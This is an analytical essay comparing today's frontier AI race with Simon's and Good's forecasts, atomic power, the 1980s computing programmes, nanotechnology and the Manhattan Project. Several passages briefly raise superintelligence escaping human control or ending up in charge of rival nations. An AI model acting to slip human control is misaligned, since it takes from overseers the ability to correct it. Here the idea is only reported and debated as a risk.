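# How new is frontier AI development? A comparison with earlier technology races and weapons programmes

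## What do AI developers say they are building, and what would make it unprecedented?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A small number of companies do most of that work, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and, in China, Alibaba. Most people know frontier AI through chatbots and coding assistants, but several of the companies say they mean to build machines that surpass people at nearly all mental work. Some of their own leaders add that such machines could escape human control. To make sense of these statements, people often compare frontier AI to the Manhattan Project (the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb), the space race or the spread of electricity. Whether any of these comparisons fits depends on what exactly the developers claim to be doing, and on which part of it is being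 compared.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most mental work at least as well as skilled people. Developers' definitions differ, and one developer can have more than one. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A later OpenAI web page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". An economist could test the Charter's definition, at least in principle, by comparing people and machines job by job, though a system could pass while failing at things nobody pays for. Testing whether a system is "generally smarter" would require a measure of general intelligence, and there is no agreed measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI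 Race*, use a stricter definition still, under which AGI would match "the most competent humans" on most cognitive tasks. They note that a few writers think AGI is already here, a dispute that depends partly on which definition is used.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

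Many researchers expect to get from AGI to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research better, and so on. The improvements could come from better algorithms, better chips, or more chip factories. If they compound fast enough, the result is what the literature calls an "intelligence explosion".

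A general-purpose technology is a more familiar idea. It is a technology, such as electricity, that spreads into most of the economy and changes how other things are made. The term does not imply that the technology thinks or could escape its owners' control, so a person can believe that AI is among the most important general-purpose technologies and still think talk of superintelligence is nonsense.

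### What the developers have said, 2010 to 2026

The ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) predates today's AI products. In August 2010, Demis Hassabis told a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area that he would talk about "different approaches to building…" and hesitated before adding "AGI", Hodson recounts in *DeepMind and Google*. He launched DeepMind that year. In a message to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published, he recalled that many people then thought of general AI as "a farfetched science fiction technology". After Google bought the company in 2014, he described it at a Google event as "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI" and said its mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else", IBTimes UK reported. DeepMind had a little over a hundred research scientists at the time.

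OpenAI's Charter followed in April 2018 (The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 10 April 2018). OpenAI undertook to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", and said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It was concerned about a late race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter is unusual for a technology company because it names an outcome for humanity and accepts that a rival might be the one to achieve it.

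Anthropic prefers the phrase "powerful AI". In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that it expected such systems in "late 2026 or early 2027". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the full definition in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would use every interface open to a person working at a computer, and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. It would have no body, but could operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. The hardware used to train it could then run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is well beyond the Charter's definition of AGI, largely because of the number and speed of the copies. Amodei was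 less definite about timing than Anthropic had been ten months earlier, writing that powerful AI might be only one or two years away or considerably further off.

Meta took up the subject of superintelligence late. In an internal memo of 30 June 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division to hold all of the company's AI work under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling firm Scale AI. Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity* quotes him as writing that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he was committed to "doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way". It is less clear what he meant by superintelligence. Brodsky, in *Meta's superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering*, describes Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" as an assistant in devices such as smart glasses that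 manages information and anticipates its owner's needs. Fortune (2025) judged that Meta's mission had not changed and that it was still improving the products that keep people on its social-media platforms, whose advertising brings in nearly all of its revenue.

Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud-computing company, has stated a similar goal. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told its Apsara conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. However, one firm's ambition is weak evidence of a national one, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

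OpenAI also set dates for a narrower goal, automating AI research. Harvey's *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive announced the plan on a livestream in October 2025. The company was working towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman restated the wider purpose as putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". His text is longer than the Charter but uses the abbreviation AGI twice, compared with the Charter's twelve times. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the intern-level goal by its own measurements and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It conceded that "we do not yet know how to safely get all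 the way" to full recursive self-improvement.

Wang made the most sweeping statement so far on 22 November 2026, when he posted that "superintelligence is arriving". In his view, intelligence no longer kept models from greatly surpassing people in every field, and the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the post at length, including his doubt that people could keep control of unconstrained self-improvement. He also rejected the idea that any of this was inevitable. Mint reported that Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, wrote the same day that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived".

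Wang predicted superintelligence and listed what was still missing, while Musk said it had already arrived. Wang was reacting to an announcement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, nobody had yet checked the work. Even if correct, the proof would be a spectacular result in one branch of mathematics, with a human expert guiding the early stages, whereas the definition of superintelligence covers virtually every field. Some critics reject the premise altogether. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein: "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." She worries instead about the people who control the software.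 The statistician Will Fithian broadly agreed with Wang's warning but pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down.

In late 2026, AI systems can do a great deal of skilled work under supervision. OpenAI reports that its agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks, can handle well-defined research jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people set the priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In August OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence of critical cyber capabilities. Wang calls coding "nearly solved". Nearly all of this evidence comes from developers describing their own products, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which of its agents' tasks had succeeded.

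### Three senses of "unprecedented"

People who call frontier AI unprecedented may mean its builders' claims, the way they organise and fund the work, or the technology itself. Evidence that one of these is unprecedented is not evidence that the others are. In 2010, for example, DeepMind already made an extraordinary claim about what it was building, but it was organised and funded like other start-ups and had no machine close to what it described.

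Readers can test whether AI developers' claims are new, without taking a view on AI, by comparing them with what earlier builders promised and feared. The comparison doesn't show whether the claims are true, because an unprecedented promise can still be false, even if it is sincere. A statement like Wang's is decent evidence of what people in the industry believe, or want others to believe. It is much weaker evidence of what will happen, particularly when a term as broad as "superintelligence" can cover both a shopping assistant and a successor to humanity.

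Budgets, contracts and share registers give firmer evidence of how the work is organised, including who pays, who decides and who could stop it. Meta expects capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, driven largely by AI, as Lichtenberg reported in *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026). It also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Wang's old company. Altman admits that OpenAI's habit of "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and explains it by a belief in future universal prosperity. OpenAI's Charter says the company's "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity, which is unusual for a company. Anthropic's public share offering lets ordinary investors put money behind beliefs about superintelligence. All of this could be historically new even if AGI never comes, because the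 money involved is real either way.

Judging the technology itself is harder, because much of the argument concerns machines that do not exist. The case for novelty usually starts from the idea that AI could do research itself, whereas earlier inventions only assisted researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency gains let each unit of it do about ten times as much work each year, so the "population" of AI researchers at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI's contribution is small. But if AI effort matched human effort, with each counted as one unit, the total would be two. A year later, on the same trends,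 human effort would still be about one unit and AI effort would be 25, for a total of about 26.

From this they conclude that a century of technological progress could fit into less than ten years. To illustrate, they imagine the years since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project then takes three months from launch to Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours. They see this as a problem because people would not speed up to match. Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev.

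If the argument is right, AI would have a property that no steam engine or power station had. But the argument depends on the trends lasting until parity and beyond, and on AI effort being a real substitute for human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields which need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would gain less. Rendall and colleagues record another objection, that even brilliant ideas change nothing until they pass through procurement and production. The arithmetic therefore supports a conditional claim about future systems, but doesn't show that the systems of 2026 break with the past.

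### The reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases used to judge a new one. Developers tend to pick their own, and each choice emphasises some features of AI and leaves out others. Hassabis chose Apollo, a peaceful programme that achieved a fixed goal. Altman, writing in 2026, chose steam engines and electricity, and predicted that what people can do with AI will "dwarf" what they could do with those. Amodei compares AI to a rival state, asking readers to imagine being a national security adviser on the day a country of 50 million geniuses appears. Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the atomic bomb, called building one "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis". He was comparing only the intellectual difficulty of the two, not their cost, control or danger.

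Private companies are building frontier AI largely on their own initiative, and whether that seems new depends on what AI is compared with. It looks very new next to a weapon like the atomic bomb, because a government ordered that work, paid for it and owned the result. Private initiative is unremarkable in industries such as railways or electric power. It is also common among inventions, since inventors have often worked for themselves or for a firm.

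A writer can make any event look unprecedented by drawing the comparison class narrowly enough, or routine by drawing it widely enough ("new technologies that worried people"). It is safer to name the feature in question first and then collect the cases that share it, including the inconvenient ones. The result may still be mixed. Rendall and colleagues take past arms races as their reference class and find three dangers in a race to superintelligence. Two of them, falling behind a rival and setting off a war, are old. They regard only the third danger, that the superintelligence might end up in charge of both rivals, as new.

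## Have the builders of earlier technologies promised this much?

The size of the AI developers' promise is easy to compare with the past, because earlier builders published their promises. The five closest cases are Herbert Simon's forecast of machines that could do any human work, I. J. Good's argument that one such machine would be the last invention people needed, and the promises made for atomic power, the state computing programmes of the 1980s, and molecular nanotechnology.

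### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research in the 1950s, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the forecast to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines could not do all human work by either date.

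His next sentence was more cautious. He expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, those where the machines' lead over them was smallest, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have had human-level machines in mind. That seems too generous, because people can keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines can do all of them. The caveat therefore limits Simon's forecast about employment, but not his forecast about what machines would be able to do.

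He had been just as bold in a 1957 lecture that he wrote with his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints the passage in which they announced "machines that think, that learn, and that create" and said that "in a visible future" these machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. They also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would write music that critics took seriously. The best chess programs of 1968 were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in an anonymous catalogue of AI predictions. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue in 1997.

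Simon's forecast included no budget. Researchers worked on ordinary grants, many of them from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some histories date the first "AI winter" to about 1973, when DARPA cut its AI funding and a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support at all but two universities. By then the laboratories had programs that could handle carefully simplified problems, but little that worked outside them.

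### Good's last invention

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Simon had forecast that machines would catch up with people, and Good asked what would happen after that. The argument in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
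2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided, as Good put it, that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

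The first three steps are close to true by definition, but the fourth is open to question. Good compared his machine with any one person, but it takes thousands of engineers to design a computer, and a machine that beats the best of them might still fall short of all of them together. Running many copies of the machine would close that gap, which is one reason the copies matter so much in Amodei's "country of geniuses". The fourth step also assumes that the designers improve at least as fast as designing the next machine gets harder. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no evidence for this assumption.

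Good gave dates and prices elsewhere, which Muehlhauser collects. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, with a range of roughly 13 to 30. He thought a machine costing about $100 million could then design a better one, and people would no longer need to work. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year and put the cost between about $50 million and $5 billion. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000. In 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years.

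All of those dates have passed, and nobody funded a project to build Good's machine. But his argument doesn't depend on the dates, because it's about what would follow if the machine existed. He also wanted it built soon, and his paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

### Electricity too cheap to meter

Lewis Strauss was better placed than Simon or Good to act on a promise, because he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear research. In 1954 he told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted an end to great famines, effortless travel by sea and air, and a lifespan "far longer than ours".

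Thomas Wellock, the historian who wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found no evidence in Strauss's papers that he meant fusion, although defenders of the nuclear industry have long argued that he did. Fusion joins light atoms, and Strauss's agency was then studying it in secret. The speech dealt throughout with fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that reactors use, and when Strauss did discuss fusion publicly in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. A few days after the speech, reporters asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He compared cheap electricity to water, which many households then got without a meter. He was therefore promising power too cheap to be worth measuring each customer's use, rather than free power. Strauss, who died in 1974, set no year, but said the day might be "close at hand" and that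 he hoped to live to see it.

The electricity companies did not welcome the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel were free, a utility would still have to pay for the power station and the wires. Strauss himself did not want public spending to assume that the promise would soon come true. The New Zealand Press Association's *Development of Atom Power* reported that in 1956 he opposed proposals in Congress for a large government programme of atomic power stations and said "we are not engaged in a kilowatt race".

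Governments and utilities did build reactors, and nuclear power now supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, but it has not been cheap. The two newest American reactors, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion. Unlike Simon's machines, which didn't arrive on time, Strauss's reactors worked, and only the economic promise failed. AI could also work but fail economically if a system that could do most mental work cost too much to run, or needed so many people to check it that it saved little labour.

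### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Japan's government went further than Strauss by making its promise a national plan. The Fifth Generation project was to produce a new kind of computer for the 1990s, with intelligence that would "approach that of a human being", according to the summary published by JIPDEC (1982), a Japanese body that promoted computing. The planners hoped to build it in about ten years. Users would talk to the machines in everyday language and show them pictures. The machines would learn, draw inferences, translate, and write programs from a plain description of what the user wanted. The planners expected them to raise productivity in farming and public services, save energy and help care for old people.

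The plan caused alarm in the United States, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984), in *The fifth generation*, did much to spread it. They told American readers that Japan meant to spend about $450 million in seed money, which companies would match or double, on machines that could make decisions. They compared the AI of their day to the car of 1890 and thought Japan was about to begin mass production. Feigenbaum had a stake in the matter because he was a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. When he and McCorduck visited the project's new institute, ICOT, in August 1982, they found forty young researchers at long tables in one room, with a few computers in the corner, including a couple of Apple IIs.

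*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the government spent ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, between 1982 and 1992, and employed around 100 young engineers. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes a working machine with about 1,000 processors, an operating system, and experimental software for jobs such as legal reasoning. But the computer industry had moved in another direction. In June 1992 the New York Times reported, in a story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The story credited the project with training hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, remarked that critics had called it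 too reckless at the start and now complained that it had not achieved "such grand goals".

*Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) defends the project as basic research for the benefit of the world, never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. This is hard to reconcile with the plan, in which JIPDEC listed meeting international competition among the aims and said the project would give Japan "bargaining power". *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, an outside assessment, offers a better excuse. It found that the planners had fixed ten years of basic research in advance, down to the milestones and the hardware, and that research of this kind cannot be scheduled so tightly.

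The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA spent an extra $1 billion from 1983 to 1993, as Roland and Shiman recount in *Strategic Computing* (2002). The plan sent to Congress in October 1983, quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, raised the prospect of "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could scout and attack over long distances. DARPA tied the money to a robotic vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-management software for the Navy. It also set testable targets. One was to understand speech with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office, or 500 words in a noisy place, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

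Roland and Shiman judge that the initiative produced significant technical successes but never achieved machine intelligence. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, suggests that many of the initiative's goals were premature. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, had made a similar point in 1977, when he said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

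### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things by putting atoms in place. He wrote that they would "let us build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". They could also build more assemblers, so a few could become trillions and manufactured goods could become extremely cheap. Drexler expected molecular machines to repair cells and hold off ageing. He also warned that self-copying machines might escape and destroy the living world. He argued from physics and from the example of living cells, which already build with molecular machinery, and his argument did not depend on a particular date.

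Large public funding came fourteen years later and went mostly to other work. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, with a first annual budget of a little under half a billion dollars. Clinton spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel, of storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and of finding tumours when they were only a few cells across. He added that some of this might take twenty years or more. Federal agencies have since put more than $40 billion into the initiative. Scientists have produced new materials, coatings and ways of delivering drugs, but nobody has built the kind of assembler Drexler described.

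Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought nobody could build an assembler. He argued that it would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, that there would be no room for the fingers, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that enzymes work without them. In a 2006 review, the US National Academies left the question open, saying that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could do. Meanwhile, "nanotechnology" had come to mean almost any work with structures measured in billionths of a metre. Zuckerberg's use of "personal superintelligence" may be an early sign that the meaning of "superintelligence" is broadening too.

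### What the failed forecasts show

People were making promises as large as today's at least sixty years ago, and nobody met the dates that Simon, Good or the Japanese planners set. Sceptics often infer that the present promise will fail too. How strongly the record supports that inference depends partly on whose forecasts it includes.

People remember the boldest forecasts, but others at the time were more cautious. The most extravagant quotation of the period may be false. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article, though Minsky did predict in his 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Among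 the more cautious, Burck (1964) wrote in *Fortune*, in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, of "the colossal job that remains to be done". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The largest group therefore expected them after 2022, a forecast that has not yet been proved wrong.

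Muehlhauser also found that experts seldom discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. He knows of only three published individual forecasts between 1971 and 1992, and thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems. On this record, some prominent founders were badly wrong once and a Japanese government plan later overreached, but the whole field did not make false promises every decade.

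That is still a reason to distrust dates. Simon and Newell predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. If OpenAI's automated AI researcher also took four times as long as predicted, it would arrive in about 2035 instead of March 2028. One chess program is a poor basis for a correction factor, but the record supports little more than a correction of this kind. It makes a late arrival more likely, but is much weaker evidence about whether the automated researcher will arrive at all.

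The Fifth Generation plan is the best evidence that a goal can be achievable even if it misses its deadline. In 1982 the national programme aimed to build a computer that could converse in everyday language, interpret pictures, translate, and write programs from a plain description. Chatbots and coding assistants now do all of these things, though not always reliably. They arrived some thirty years late and use a different method. ICOT built machines to reason logically from stored knowledge, whereas today's models learn from very large amounts of data. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suspected as early as 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable job. The artificial neural networks inside today's models fit that description fairly well.

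This reply to the sceptics is good, but past builders could also point to measured abilities. By 1986 an expert system called R1 was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by configuring customers' orders. Many early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human intellect, but when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, it could do nothing except play chess. In 1982 *Fortune* used the term "first-step fallacy" for this mistake of assuming that success with a simple system is the first step towards an intelligent machine.

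Today's systems are a stronger case because they are broader. R1 configured computers, while one current model can write software, translate a contract and help a mathematician with a proof. That makes it much harder to argue that the system has merely found a trick for one task. But breadth doesn't show that the remaining steps to AGI are small, and a developer who says they are is making the same kind of forecast Simon made.

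### Which parts of today's promise have no match

Very little of the wording is new. Simon promised machines that could do any human work, and Good described recursive self-improvement in 1959. Strauss predicted longer lives and an end to famine. Drexler promised material abundance and warned of catastrophe, much as Amodei does.

It is harder to find an earlier case in which the people making the largest promise also controlled a large budget for keeping it. Good made his in an argument and Drexler in a book, but neither had such a budget. Strauss had an agency, but he told the science writers that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions" and that he was speaking for himself. The National Nanotechnology Initiative had billions of dollars but promised much less than Drexler. The two computing programmes of the 1980s come closest, since both spent substantial public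 money pursuing machine intelligence. But neither promised to surpass people at nearly everything. Japan's planners wanted a machine that approached human intelligence, and DARPA wanted one that could drive, advise a pilot or help run a battle.

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the same executives make the promise and direct the spending. The sums are also much larger. Everything the Japanese government spent on the Fifth Generation project would cover little more than one day of Meta's expected capital expenditure for 2026, or less than three days after adjusting for inflation.

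The deadlines are also shorter. Simon allowed twenty years and Japan ten, long enough for the computer industry to change direction before anyone had to answer for the result. OpenAI gave itself less than two and a half years to automate AI research, so the people who set the goal will probably still be in charge when outsiders can check the result.

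## How far does the comparison with the Manhattan Project hold?

Unlike most of these earlier builders, the Manhattan Project had a very large ambition and the money to pursue it. In 1942 the US Army took charge of the effort to make an atomic bomb, and three years later it had two working types. Writers have compared AI to at least fifty different things, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison. People who compare AI with the bomb project usually mean more than that AI is important. Some use the comparison to argue that a large enough effort would succeed, others that the government should run it or that a rival must not succeed first. The history of the bomb supports some of these conclusions better than others.

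### Who has made the comparison, and why

AI researchers used the comparison long before today's companies existed. In 1977, McCarthy said, partly as a joke, that AI would need a fraction of a Manhattan Project. Ron Brachman, who had directed DARPA's research on cognitive systems, meant the comparison more literally when he said that creating an AI system as competent as a three-year-old would probably take a Manhattan Project. Martin and Halina report his remark in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* and note that people commonly described DeepMind's work in the same way.

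In 2015 Sam Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in an email to Elon Musk that later became a court exhibit. That December they and several others founded OpenAI as a private non-profit. Unlike the Manhattan Project, OpenAI had no government client and no weapon to deliver.

In *The Project*, a 2024 essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd that a start-up might be left to develop superintelligence, and asked readers to imagine "letting Uber just improvise" the atomic bomb. He expected the government to step in because he thought private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and commercial rivals would find it hard to slow down when a model looked unsafe. Above all, he thought no chief executive should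 have sole command of what might be the most powerful weapon in the world.

He thought the companies might merge more or less voluntarily, or work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, while a core team of a few hundred people moved to a secure site. He did not expect the Army to put AI researchers in uniform, and he admitted that the project would be "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. In late 2026 the leading companies were still separate competitors, although his deadline had not yet passed.

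His forecast depends on AI being like a finished weapon. Private firms supply most of what goes into making a bomber, including the steel and the factory's electricity, while the government keeps the design and the last stages of production secret. If a trained model is like the steel, and becomes a weapon only when someone combines it with military data and equipment, a government could guard the last steps and leave the rest to industry. That would be much harder if a model could design weapons or break into protected networks without further work.

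American officials took up the comparison soon after Aschenbrenner's essay. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted Congress to fund the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through long-term contracts, so private firms would still have done most of the building. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recounts. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which his department called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised an American victory. The Department of Energy has an institutional reason to favour the comparison, because it owns the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge that grew out of the wartime project.

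President Trump made the comparison official in November 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14363 and launched the Genesis Mission. According to Common Dreams (2026), the order describes a race for global technological dominance and a task comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. But the mission is narrower than this suggests. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research. It did not set up a government project to build AGI, which the companies continued to pursue themselves.

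Opponents soon objected to this use of history. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, responded to the commission's recommendation by saying, "An AGI race is a suicide race." The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that once people accept the comparison, any limit on AI companies looks as unpatriotic as trying to block the Manhattan Project.

### How the wartime project worked

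The Manhattan Project started slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, and the government formed a committee on uranium. Enrico Fermi had to wait months for a $6,000 grant for his work on a chain reaction. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner recounts that Washington did not launch a full-scale effort until December 1941, and he expects the government to be just as late with AI.

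From 1942 the Manhattan Project had one client, the US government, acting through the Army Corps of Engineers and General Leslie Groves. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, workers separated uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the far more common uranium-238. Reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Companies built and ran much of this under contract, but the government paid for it and owned everything it produced. At its peak the project employed about 40,500 people, excluding construction workers, according to *A+AI* (2024), a paper on AI's threats to society.

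Most Manhattan Project workers did not know what they were making. Groves's security officers told each worker only what the job required, and the government classified the answers to the main design problems. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the project, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, well after Soviet spies had learned them.

Physicists had done much of the basic science before the Manhattan Project began. Martin and Halina stress that by 1942 scientists could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, including the discovery of fission in 1938. They knew that enough of the right material, packed into a small enough space, would explode. The hard questions were how to obtain the material and how to pack it.

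Martin and Halina go a little far when they say that the project needed very little new nuclear physics. Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, after the Army had taken over the project. In 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would begin to react too early in the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, so they had to develop a different design in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core evenly from all sides. These serious surprises changed the design of the weapon but not the principle behind it.

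The scientists set off a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test, and nobody on the project could doubt that it had worked. They were so sure the simpler uranium design would work that the Army used it on Hiroshima without a full test.

Fear of a German bomb drove the early work, although Germany had decided against a crash programme in June 1942 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Later, the project's leaders kept going because they wanted a bomb in time for the war in the Pacific and did not want to have spent unprecedented sums on something that contributed nothing to the war, according to an engineering history by Brian Potter summarised in The Diff, a business newsletter.

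### The two efforts side by side

| | Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Client | One government | Investors, businesses and consumers, with governments among the customers |
| Deliverable | A bomb | Products on sale now, and AGI or superintelligence later |
| Scientific basis | A theory of fission that came before the weapon | Methods that work, without an agreed theory of intelligence |
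| Test of success | One explosion | Many benchmarks, and disputes over definitions |
| Experts | Gathered at a few sites under Army control | Spread among rival companies and universities in several countries |
| Secrecy | The Army hid the project's existence | Companies advertise the goal and sell access, but guard many of their methods |
| Control of the result | The government kept every bomb | Companies decide what to release to the public |

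In a 2019 essay, Martin, a historian, and Halina, a philosopher, listed five ways in which AI differed from the Manhattan Project. The differences in money and urgency have changed most since then. At the time, no single AI project came near the bomb's cost of about $30 billion in today's money. Martin and Halina thought a technical project could get that much only from a wealthy state, and probably only in wartime. Meta alone expects to spend more than four times as much in 2026, in peacetime. They also thought worries about AI were weaker than the fear of Nazi Germany. Such fears are hard to compare precisely, but an American president has since told his government that it is in a race for dominance, and several developers say their own work might end in catastrophe.

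Martin and Halina are still right that nobody has a theory of intelligence that does for AI what the theory of fission did for the bomb. They inferred that a crash AI programme would therefore be a much riskier investment, but this inference is weaker than they thought. Since 2019, companies have made their models far more capable without such a theory, largely by training bigger models on more data. The lack of theory still makes the results hard to predict. Physicists knew roughly what a bomb would do before they built one, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do by testing it after training.

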